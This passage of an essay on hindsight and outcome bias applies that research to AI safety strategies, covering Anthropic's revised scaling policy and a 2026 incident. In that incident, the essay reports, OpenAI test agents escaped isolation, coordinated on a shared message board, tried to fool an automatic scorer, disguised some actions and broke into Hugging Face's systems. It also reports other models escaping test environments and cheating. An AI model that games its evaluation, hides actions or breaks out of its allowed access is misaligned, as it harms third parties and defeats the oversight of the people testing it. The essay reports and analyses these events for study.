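Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when their errors were independent. Opus and Sol also became less accurate with independent reports, because they followed the instruction and ignored real evidence.

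The experiment was about combining reports, not judging strategies, and a grader can't know exactly how much two opinions about ChatGPT depend on each other. But the experiment shows that "count ChatGPT only once" would be too crude a rule for reading other people's views. A columnist who repeats the news adds no evidence, but a researcher who spent a week testing the model may have found something the news left out. The grader should give that finding some weight, though less than she would give evidence from an unrelated system.

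## What experiments show about judging decisions after the outcome is known

Clara could catch her double counting because she knew exactly what she had believed before the launch. Most real graders have to rely on memory, and psychologists have found that learning how something turned out changes what people think they expected.

This is *hindsight bias*: once people know an outcome, they think it was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias*, as with Anna's lost bet, is the tendency to rate a decision by its result. A grader with hindsight bias thinks OpenAI must have known that ChatGPT would set off a race, while one with outcome bias may accept that nobody could have known and still think less of the decision because the race happened. Both biases can also favour a strategy. After the Bletchley summit, people could easily think that a popular chatbot had always been bound to alert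 governments to AI risk, and praise OpenAI for foresight it may not have had.

Hindsight bias can also lead to double counting. Suppose that after the chatbot succeeds, Clara remembers having given a probability of 0.5 that AI is close, when she actually gave 0.3. She now puts the ex ante value of the release at −1.0 instead of −3.0. If she then updates on the chatbot's success, her probability rises to 0.75 and the value to +1.5, whereas the correct figures are 0.5625 and −0.375. She has counted the success twice, once in misremembering her earlier probability and once in applying Bayes' rule, and she won't find the mistake by checking her arithmetic.

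### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. In one, people read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account described both sides' strengths and weaknesses but left out the ending. Fischhoff then told four groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending, and told a fifth group nothing more. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the account.

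| Ending | Estimate by people told no ending | Estimate by people told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People who thought a given ending had happened rated it 15 to 23 percentage points more probable than others did. The British actually won, so three of the four groups were finding good reasons for an ending that never happened. The ending people were given also affected which details in the account they thought mattered.

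Some of this rise could be reasonable. Someone who knows little about the war and hears that the British won has learned something about how strong the British were, just as a forecaster learned something about AI from ChatGPT. Fischhoff's later experiments addressed this by asking people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or as other students who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability. So people have trouble setting aside what they know, which an ex ante verdict requires them to do.

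One explanation, from a text on intelligence analysis by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, is that people absorb news of an outcome into what they already know so quickly that they don't notice their picture of the situation changing. Factors that had seemed relevant may then no longer seem relevant. If this is right, an honest grader with no wish to look clever can still misreport her earlier beliefs.

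Real forecasters make the same mistake about their own predictions. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, described a study in which some forecasters tried to remember what they had predicted, while others first thought about how events could have gone differently. The second group remembered their predictions better. Tetlock also found that hindsight bias was worse among "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain most things with one big idea.

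Imagining alternatives in detail, however, can make too many of them seem likely. Tetlock described experiments in which people judged when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had become inevitable, and when a violent end had become impossible. The two sets of answers roughly matched. But when the researchers asked people to imagine specific ways the crisis could have turned violent, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer, the probabilities added up to far more than one. A grader who has just imagined three detailed histories without ChatGPT could likewise overestimate the likelihood of all three.

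### Rating a doctor by what happened to the patient

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five studies of outcome bias in 1988. Undergraduates read about medical or gambling decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, and learned how the decisions turned out. They then rated the quality of the thinking, the decision-maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. All three ratings were higher after good results. Participants who were asked said that results should not affect such ratings, but results affected their own ratings anyway.

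In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded, and others read that the patient died.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, repeats this question. Participants rated the decision from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one). The average was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. If about 1,000 people read each version, the difference is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. In a later wave of the survey, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

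The two versions also gave different death rates for the operation, 8% and 2%. *Twin-2K-500* lists the rates in the same order as the outcomes, so the patient who lived seems to have taken the 8% risk. If so, people gave the better rating to the more dangerous operation, and the gap of 0.78 points understates how much the outcome influenced them.

The average verdict stayed favourable even after the death. A rating of 0.88 is close to the point on the scale that means the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable. Most arguments about safety strategies, however, concern closer calls than this. If the outcome had the same effect on a decision that people would rate at 0.5 after a success, they would rate it at about −0.3 after a failure, so the same decision would be judged bad instead of good.

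Judging by the outcome is harder to defend in the gambles than in the physician's case. The physician must have examined the patient, so a death might suggest that he had missed something, but the participants knew the gambles' odds and there was nothing to miss. Baron and Hershey's participants also rated a gambler's thinking as better when the rejected option went badly. That option's result is even weaker evidence of how well someone thought. When an AI company runs into trouble, people who then praise a less secretive rival for having released a product could be making the same mistake.

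### What experts do with near misses

Professional experience doesn't remove these problems. *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reports two studies of professional observers of world politics, both about claims that history had nearly gone another way.

In the first study, the experts judged how plausible such claims were, and they tended to reject claims of a near miss that threatened their preferred theory of the past. For example, an expert who thinks nuclear weapons reliably keep the peace has a reason to doubt that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war. Tetlock called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence.

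The second study looked at experts whose forecasts could be compared with what had happened. Those who had been wrong tended to believe that events had nearly gone the way they forecast, which Tetlock called being "almost right". Some specialists had said in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would hold on to power. After it lost power, they were especially likely to believe that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded, and would have succeeded if the plotters had been more resolute.

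Both patterns were stronger among experts who scored highly on a measure of their desire for simple, settled answers. Each reaction can be reasonable on its own, since an expert with good evidence for a theory should doubt stories that contradict it, and the coup really might have succeeded. Together the patterns look suspicious, because experts seem to have asked for more evidence for unwelcome near misses than for welcome ones. But the patterns come from separate studies, so they don't show one person applying both standards to the same event.

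People arguing about ChatGPT have many chances to use both defences. A grader who believes that competition made the chatbot boom inevitable may dismiss the suggestion that a different choice at OpenAI would have delayed it for years. Somebody who wrongly predicted strong AI laws after 2023 can point out that California's SB 1047 passed the state legislature before the governor vetoed it. That near miss should count in defence of the theory behind the forecast only if the forecaster would have given the same weight to a near miss in the other direction.

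People often agree about how easily an event could have gone differently but disagree about what would have followed. According to Tetlock, liberals and conservatives both accept that an assassin nearly killed Ronald Reagan in 1981, but they disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have survived without him as president. When Tetlock asked experts that question in the early 1990s, their answers followed their political ideology so closely that the question would have worked as well as the other items on a test of ideology.

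Some people imagine histories that differ increasingly from the real one. They say that if Hitler had died in the First World War, there would have been no Nazi regime and no second war. Others suppose that another right-wing leader would have taken his place and that history would soon have returned to much the same course. Christiano and Habryka disagreed in a similar way about how soon a boom would have come without ChatGPT. Their positions may rest on good evidence, but a general preference for one kind of story would produce the same disagreement.

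Experts with rival theories sometimes agree about how history might have gone differently, even on a politically charged subject. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports a pilot study in which experts from different schools of thought considered supposed turning points in relations between the United States and China. They agreed that several had not been turning points, and that China's intentions and capabilities would be much the same today if those events had gone differently. But agreeing that an event changed little may be easier than agreeing on how much an important event changed.

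### Gorbachev and the two camps

In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says he began studying forecasts because of an argument in which nobody seemed to learn anything. In 1984, when he was newly tenured at Berkeley, Americans were arguing bitterly about the Soviet Union, whose old leaders were dying one after another.

Liberals feared that President Reagan's confrontational policy was pushing the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism and might even end in nuclear war. Conservatives thought that the United States could contain and deter the Soviet Union, but that its totalitarian system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and began reforms more radical than either side had expected, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

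Almost everyone nonetheless felt events had proved them right. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the Soviet Union to change and had won the Cold War. Liberals said the Soviet economy was collapsing and its leaders knew it, so the change would have come anyway. Many liberals thought Reagan had, if anything, slowed the change.

*How to Win at Forecasting* (Tetlock, 2012) calls this an "outcome irrelevant learning situation", a phrase Tetlock credits to another psychologist and *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007) also describes as an older term. In such a situation, people draw the lesson they already favoured, however events turn out. Liberals had expected Reagan to provoke more repression from the Soviet leaders, and conservatives had expected the Soviet system to stay as it was, so more repression would have matched both forecasts. When the leaders reformed instead,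 each camp explained this in a way that left its view of American policy intact. If someone could explain an event and its opposite equally well, the event has a likelihood ratio of one by the standard of the previous section, and shouldn't strengthen their view.

Around 1980, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn illustrated such situations with a busy waiter who can't serve every table well. The waiter gives better service to the customers he expects to tip generously. They tip more, and he concludes that he is good at spotting generous customers. But the good service may have produced the tips. He could find out only by giving good service to some of the customers he expects to tip poorly, and he sees no reason to do that while he trusts his judgment.

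The Gorbachev case closely resembles the loop that graders of ChatGPT can fall into. Conservatives now saw the Soviet system as able to change under pressure, and they credited Reagan's policy on that basis. The policy's apparent success could then serve as evidence that pressure works on such systems. Liberals denied him credit because they saw the Soviet economy as failing, and his apparent irrelevance could then confirm that the economy had been decisive. Each verdict depended on an imagined history without Reagan, which each camp built from the beliefs that the verdict was supposed to support. Tetlock compared this to running experiments in which the scientist always gets to invent the control group's results.

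The two camps interpreting the Cold War mostly disagreed about who deserved credit for a good result. People judging ChatGPT's release can't yet say whether the result is good, because whatever catastrophe the release made more or less likely hasn't happened. They have even more room for interpretation than those camps had, since they have to imagine how the real history will end as well as how the alternative would have gone.

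Some people resist this tendency. In another class from the same course, published by Edge (2015), Tetlock borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's term "self-subversion". A self-subverting liberal might dislike Reagan and still admit that the Soviet Union could have survived without him. Tetlock presented this habit as one way good forecasters think differently about the past. Similarly, a critic of OpenAI might grant that governments could have ignored AI risk for several more years if ChatGPT had not been released, and an admirer might grant that the AI race could have been much slower.

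### When a result is fair evidence about a decision

Results can still matter to an ex ante verdict. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result can be evidence that the decision was careless.

Suppose that one surgeon in twenty is careless, and that 8% of a careless surgeon's patients die, compared with 2% of a careful surgeon's. A patient dies, and a hospital inspector knows nothing else about the surgeon. The death is four times as probable if the surgeon is careless, so the odds of carelessness rise from 1/19 to 4/19, a probability of about 17%. The inspector has good reason to look at the records, but the surgeon is still probably careful. An inspector who dismissed every surgeon after one patient's death would mostly dismiss careful surgeons.

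The patient's death can be useful evidence to an inspector who has not seen the records of the operation. If the records show exactly how the surgeon chose and performed it, the inspector can judge that directly and the death adds nothing. Baron and Hershey's participants were in the position of an inspector with such records, because they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

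The size of the effect depends on how strongly the decision's quality influences the result. If careless surgeons lost 3% of their patients instead of 8%, one death would raise the probability of carelessness only from 5% to about 7%. A long record is much more informative. Under the original rates, ten deaths in a hundred similar operations would raise that probability above 99%, provided that the patients were no sicker than usual and their deaths were independent. An AI company has few launches, and the later ones depend heavily on the earlier ones.

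The result must also be evidence of what the decision-maker could have known. Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's internal discussions from the autumn of 2022. The hype that followed ChatGPT is some evidence that the company ignored warnings, if a company that ignored warnings was more likely to set off such hype than a company that received none. But a critic who accepts that OpenAI was as surprised as everyone else can't use the hype in this way. If the company's records became public, a judge should assess its foresight mainly by those records.

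An investigation of a bad outcome can produce testable predictions as well as a judgment of the people involved. Tetlock discussed the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors froze, its instruments gave false readings and the crew failed to correct a stall. He argued that experts could explain the crash in detail afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod answered that such investigations do produce predictions, because if airlines replace the faulty sensors, there should be fewer crashes. That prediction can fail, which helps protect investigators from merely telling a good story. Another participant, Rory Sutherland, suspected that people tend to blame whatever is easiest to fix, since replacing a sensor is simpler than redesigning a cockpit or changing how pilots behave.

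Claims about ChatGPT can be useful in the same way if they also apply to other releases. "The release started a race" explains one event, while "free public releases lead rivals to launch sooner" is also a prediction about other releases, which could turn out to be wrong.

### Do these results apply to AI safety graders?

No published experiment appears to have tested hindsight or outcome bias in people judging AI safety strategies, so applying this research to those judgments is an inference.

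It is reasonable to extend these findings to people who grade AI safety strategies. Studies have found hindsight bias in students and practised forecasters, outcome bias in students and a large survey sample, and defensive reasoning about near misses in professional experts on world politics. Graders of safety strategies face several of the conditions that made Tetlock's experts unreliable, including strong prior theories, slow and ambiguous results, and counterfactuals nobody can check. Many also have careers, friendships or money tied to the answer.

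Many people in AI safety know about these biases and practise making numerical forecasts. Some have also published their earlier views, which makes it harder to misremember them. This probably helps, but Baron and Hershey's participants knew that results shouldn't affect their judgments and let them do so anyway. Expertise doesn't protect people much either. Tetlock told EA Global that when experts in his early research said they were 85% sure of something, it happened about 65% or 70% of the time.

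Long familiarity with a subject can make people slower to recognise what they are seeing. Tetlock recalled a psychology experiment in which a blurred picture gradually became clear. People who had watched from the beginning recognised it later than those who started halfway through, because they had already settled on wrong guesses. A former deputy director of the CIA said something similar had happened with East Germany, and that analysts new to the country were the quickest to see it was collapsing. That is one official's recollection, but it is a reason to doubt that the people who have followed AI the longest will interpret ChatGPT most accurately. Early users of GPT-3 had less to learn from ChatGPT's release, and they also had older theories to defend.

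Researchers could test AI safety graders by giving two groups the same account of an unfamiliar company's decision, with a good ending for one group and a bad ending for the other. ChatGPT wouldn't work as the example because the graders would already know what happened next.

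## How events of 2026 were used to judge earlier safety plans

People used two episodes in 2026 much as they had used ChatGPT, to revise their estimates of the risk and to judge earlier strategies. In a series of forum posts in April, people looked back on two years of gradual change and asked whether the AI safety movement had already lost. In July, OpenAI was testing a large number of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when hundreds of them broke into another company's computers.

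### The plan of 2024

The author of *Have we already lost?* (2026) had worked on the blog post that proposed responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, an AI company sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. The series begins with the plan for avoiding catastrophe as the author had understood it in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through these voluntary policies and through red lines that governments would enforce. A less popular alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and then spend the lead on safety.
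2. Build AI systems that can do useful research, and find ways to align or control them that work at that level, even if the same methods would fail on much stronger systems.
3. Use the AI systems' work to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The author thought people had put the least effort into this step, and that many had hoped to improvise.

The plan's supporters assumed that nobody could stop AI development soon, but that companies might agree to pause once the danger became plain. They therefore put their effort into Anthropic, tests for dangerous abilities, and practical safety methods for existing models. The author thought the AI safety community had largely carried out the plan. One reader replied that it had been the plan of one circle within that community, and that others had worked to keep different plans viable.

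The author's answer to the title question was no, but with five reasons for being more pessimistic than in 2024. The series doesn't separate changes in the risk from verdicts on the plan, although the reasons differ a good deal in this respect:

| Reason for pessimism | What it changes | Foreseeable in 2024? | Did the plan help cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker company commitments | Risk estimate and verdict | Largely | Partly |
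| Faster AI progress | Mainly the risk estimate | Partly | Possibly, through Anthropic |
| Little return from ambitious research | Both, but only slightly | Yes | No |
| Safety talent concentrated at Anthropic | Mainly the verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile US administration | Mainly the risk estimate | As a possibility | Very little |

### Five reasons for pessimism

Under the original proposal for scaling policies, companies would halt development when tests revealed dangerous abilities. By 2026 the author thought this was unlikely to work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted much less strict policies than Anthropic's, many companies' policies didn't mention stopping, and xAI had plausibly already violated its own. Anthropic, whose policy was the strictest, had then loosened it. This raises the estimate of the risk, because companies are less likely to stop in time. It also counts against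 the plan, which relied on such promises to gain time.

The news about AI progress is mostly learned shift. In 2024 people knew AI was advancing fast but had no good measure of the speed. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a graph showing that the length of the tasks AI could complete had been growing exponentially. The trend continued or accelerated over the next year, and the author could no longer rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. A plan that needs time looks worse after this news even if it did nothing to shorten timelines. But the plan included supporting Anthropic, which competes to build the most advanced models, so some of the news may be caused shift, though the author didn't estimate how much.

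The third reason concerned research that aimed to solve large parts of the alignment problem. The author named several such programmes, including mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) and attempts to build AI scientists that don't pursue goals. None had achieved a major success, which is disappointing but only weak evidence about whether the research was worth trying. Suppose there were four such programmes, each with an independent 10% chance of a major success by 2026. The probability that all four would fail was about 66% (0.9⁴). With a 20% chance each, it was still 41%, so four failures are only 1.6 times as probable at the lower chance of success. The plan had also treated interpretability as something to prepare now and hand to AI researchers later, and it was too early to judge it for that purpose.

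The concentration of talent is the clearest example of something the plan helped to cause. The author estimated that Anthropic already employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation in 2024, and a majority by 2026. The author didn't think this was necessarily bad, since a plan that depends on Anthropic winning requires that concentration. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question or lets its commercial interests bias its reasoning, a large part of the field may make the same mistake. One reader called the talent estimate exaggerated because there are many other AI safety organisations. Another found it plausible for technical work, because the most worrying behaviour appears only in large models that outsiders struggle to study.

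The author thought the US election result of November 2024 put AI governance on "hard mode". The new administration revoked measures the author had considered promising, opposed AI safety by name, and damaged relations with allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need. In mid-2024, planners couldn't have known who would win, but they could have seen that the government might change. A critic who judges them by what they could have known then can therefore fault them for having no good alternative in case it did, but not for the result. One reader thought the movement had made its political position worse, because an AI safety company had missed a chance to gain credibility on the right by publicly tackling evidence of racial bias in language models.

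### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide safeguards on its own, because if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

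An appendix keeps part of the pledge to pause. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had made a strong case that the risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if all competitors with such models could make strong arguments for safety and Anthropic didn't yet match them. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

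Anthropic assessed its old policy when it announced the new one. It thought the policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. To support these claims of outside influence, Anthropic would need to show what would have happened without its policy, and it doesn't. Seven companies had published safety policies by the end of the Bletchley summit, less than two months after Anthropic's first version, so the summit may partly explain why other companies adopted them.

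Anthropic thought the policy had mostly failed to produce agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic said it also changed the policy because of the political climate and because no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone.

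In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, denied that high risk from current systems had prompted the revision, or that Anthropic had only just realised that strong regulation was unlikely. He had been arguing for the change for about a year because he thought the old design had flaws. For example, it implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models from state-backed hackers. He saw no realistic way to do this in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that it amounted to a pause. So the revision is evidence about the policy's design and about politics over several years, and a grader who treats it as news from February 2026 will misdate that evidence. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

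Karnofsky had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, and he remembered its purpose differently from how the April series described it. He said that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had wanted the policies to push companies towards better safeguards, give lawmakers practices they could copy, and build agreement about the risks. The policies did fairly well by these goals, but they look like a failure by the April series' goal of halting dangerous development.

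The original METR text supports both memories. METR wrote that people should expect companies to halt when they found dangerous abilities, but it also suggested a clause that would let a company continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks anyway. Karnofsky admitted that the text had overestimated political support and how much tests would reveal. He works for Anthropic and designed the new policy, so he has an interest in defining success in a way that the policy can meet. But the escape clause dates from 2023, so anyone planning in 2024 could have read it.

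### Reasons for optimism

The third part of *Have we already lost?* begins with some benefits of the bad news. It says that fast progress made the dangers concrete, and that people reason better about concrete dangers than abstract ones. Anthropic, for instance, decided not to release its model Mythos to the public because it might help people exploit weaknesses in software. The paper also says that American hostility made European governments more willing to act independently. Readers were sceptical. One asked what a European leader could do to slow Anthropic down, but also noted that Taiwan's chip factories depend on Dutch equipment.

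Other reasons for hope had not changed since 2024. Almost nobody wants to die because of misaligned AI, the American public distrusts AI companies (mostly over jobs and electricity), and most government safety institutes still exist. A grader who already counted these in 2024 shouldn't lower their risk estimate again because of them. The institutes' survival through a hostile period, when they could have closed, might justify a small change.

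Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in the quality of its models despite having less computing power, which gave the author a new reason to find it more plausible that a careful company could gain a lead. The author had also listed Anthropic's dominance as a reason for pessimism. Both points can hold, because a strong Anthropic can improve the chance of a careful leader and also make the field less independent.

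The other new reason was that improvised alignment methods had worked on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still poor at acting covertly without much prompting, and nobody had seen them pursue particular goals coherently or deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work. A reader replied that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario also predicted this behaviour at this stage, because its trouble begins with later systems. If so, the good behaviour is about as likely in that scenario as in a safer future, and does little to show which is coming. Within three months, the July attack gave people a reason to reconsider the author's claim.

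### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, and it used fewer safeguards than in its public products to see their full abilities. It had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online before the break-in. One internal research model was responsible for most of this activity.

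METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

METR carried out an investigation of the agents with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours. But they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer, though early reports had suggested that the agents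 wanted the answers to the test. OpenAI says its version of the test didn't include the check they expected, so their efforts didn't improve their scores.

The investigation was brief and covered only part of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents remained active inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

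### Revising the risk

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, but found hundreds working together. Some accepted failure on their own task to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, agents had disguised some actions as others, mostly in small experiments. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier.

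That phrase describes a distance on a scale of severity, not a probability above 50%. When a reader asked how a takeover could happen so soon, another pointed to Cotra's later clarification. Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be *capable* of sustaining a hidden operation inside an AI company. A takeover might follow if that operation recruited newer models and the company handed them more and more of its work. She also feared that later agents would hide better, so people might not get another warning this clear.

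*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* described a change of feeling as much as of belief. Its writer worked for an AI safety organisation and had put the probability of doom at 5–15%, but had never really believed in the more extreme scenarios. After the attack, a serious loss of control seemed the default outcome unless society responded. The writer still thought society would probably avoid it, and admitted to reasoning largely from gut feeling.

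The writer also noted that many people in AI safety had already understood much of this, and that the vividness of the attack had removed an emotional barrier. Part of the update was therefore based on older evidence that the writer could have learned from sooner, as it was for many people who first noticed language models through ChatGPT. The writer shouldn't count that evidence again later.

Others were less alarmed, including Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said in November that the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He argued that open models were part of the answer to the industry's risks. He knew about the attack because his company had been the victim, but he also had a commercial interest in open models, which his company hosts. Exame commented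 that studying such failures helps people build protections but does not give a rate for future catastrophes. That limit applies to the alarmed estimates as much as to his.

A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent hadn't been trying to break things and had behaved rather cautiously. A reader of Cotra's post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for a system that was trying very hard to finish its task. But Cotra's fear doesn't depend on malice. If agents break into a company because it helps with a task, people who later give agents more ambitious tasks have reason to worry.

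OpenAI's figures give some support to those who blame the conditions of the test. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks, a lot of time to reason and weak safeguards were more likely to misbehave, whether or not advanced agents do so in general. OpenAI's choices may therefore have made the event weaker evidence about AI elsewhere. They can't explain everything, though, since OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had been increasing during training.

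### Verdicts on OpenAI

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and called the decisions of its leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He justified the inquiry by citing recent warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence. Such warnings can make carelessness more serious, since a company handling something very dangerous should take more care, but they can't show that OpenAI was careless, because that depends on what it knew and did.

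In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, the company opened a security investigation after the agents caused an outage. It closed some of their routes, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. But OpenAI says that the people leading this response didn't know about the message board or what the earlier activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance.

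A verdict based on what people knew at the time can therefore be harsher on the company than on the managers who restarted the tests. If OpenAI's account is right, the managers lacked a warning that their colleagues had, and the company should have passed it on. Some of OpenAI's later evidence should carry less weight in this verdict, because OpenAI detected the rise in cheating during training using monitors it had improved with lessons from the attack. Those results show what the records contained, but staff in June had only their older tools.

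California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the complaint accuses the company of testing risky models in an unsafe environment, creating a foreseeable threat and ignoring warnings. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these claims. When Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued over the attack earlier, OpenAI called that lawsuit completely without merit but accepted that the breach was serious.

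OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and a failure of alignment as well as security. It promised better isolation for its tests, less internet access and much more monitoring. The writer who felt the risk in their bones was harsher, concluding that OpenAI had disclosed problems only when others forced it to and that the public might never have heard of the attack if Hugging Face had kept quiet. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says its own security alert led it to discover its role on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. This was quick, but the break-in was already public, so OpenAI's speed is weak evidence of how it would have handled an attack it could have kept secret.

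### Warnings and pauses

In a forum thread, *lc's Shortform*, one participant admitted to not having publicly predicted the attack and credited someone else who had, but thought there were good precedents for it. In April, Anthropic's Mythos had escaped from a test environment after being told to. A month before the attack, METR had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other model it had measured.

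These precedents predate the attack, so they weren't invented in hindsight, but hindsight can affect which ones people pick. One showed that a model could escape, and the other that a model would cheat. Neither involved hundreds of agents cooperating, and it was the cooperation that surprised Cotra, who knew the field very well. Based on what was known before the attack, it is reasonable to argue that OpenAI should have expected agents to cheat and try to escape, and should have isolated them better. It is harder to argue that the company should have expected hundreds of them to cooperate.

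People also used the attack to argue about whether AI companies can be trusted to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models afterwards and said that it would pace the growth of their abilities when safeguards needed time to catch up. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says that only outside regulation would slow the companies, a view its writer held less confidently before the attack. OpenAI's delay shows that a company can slow down without a law. But OpenAI acted after the harm, whereas the planners of 2024 had hoped that companies would stop when tests revealed a danger, before anyone was harmed.

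California alleges that the improvements were not enough. According to its complaint, an agent escaped from another training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the argument about pausing turned to China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate uncontrolled. The attack gave the senators a reason to want stronger safeguards, but it wasn't evidence of how China would respond to an American pause.

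People also treated the investigation as evidence about voluntary oversight. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing independent scrutiny. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as plane crash investigators, required by law if companies refused. METR also called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The limited investigation did, however, correct the mistaken belief that the agents had mainly wanted the answers.

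### Did the attack open a policy window?

Dates can rule out some claims about how the attack affected Washington and weaken others. They can't prove that it made Washington pay attention, although that was easy to believe by the end of September.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Connection with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Letter from AI employees | One week after OpenAI disclosed its role |
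| 9 September | Hawley's letter to OpenAI | Directly about the attack |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | Possible, but with other likely causes |
| 30 September | Senate hearing | The attack was the main example |
| 30 September | Official confirms federal inquiry into AI companies | Inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Directly about the attack and later incidents |

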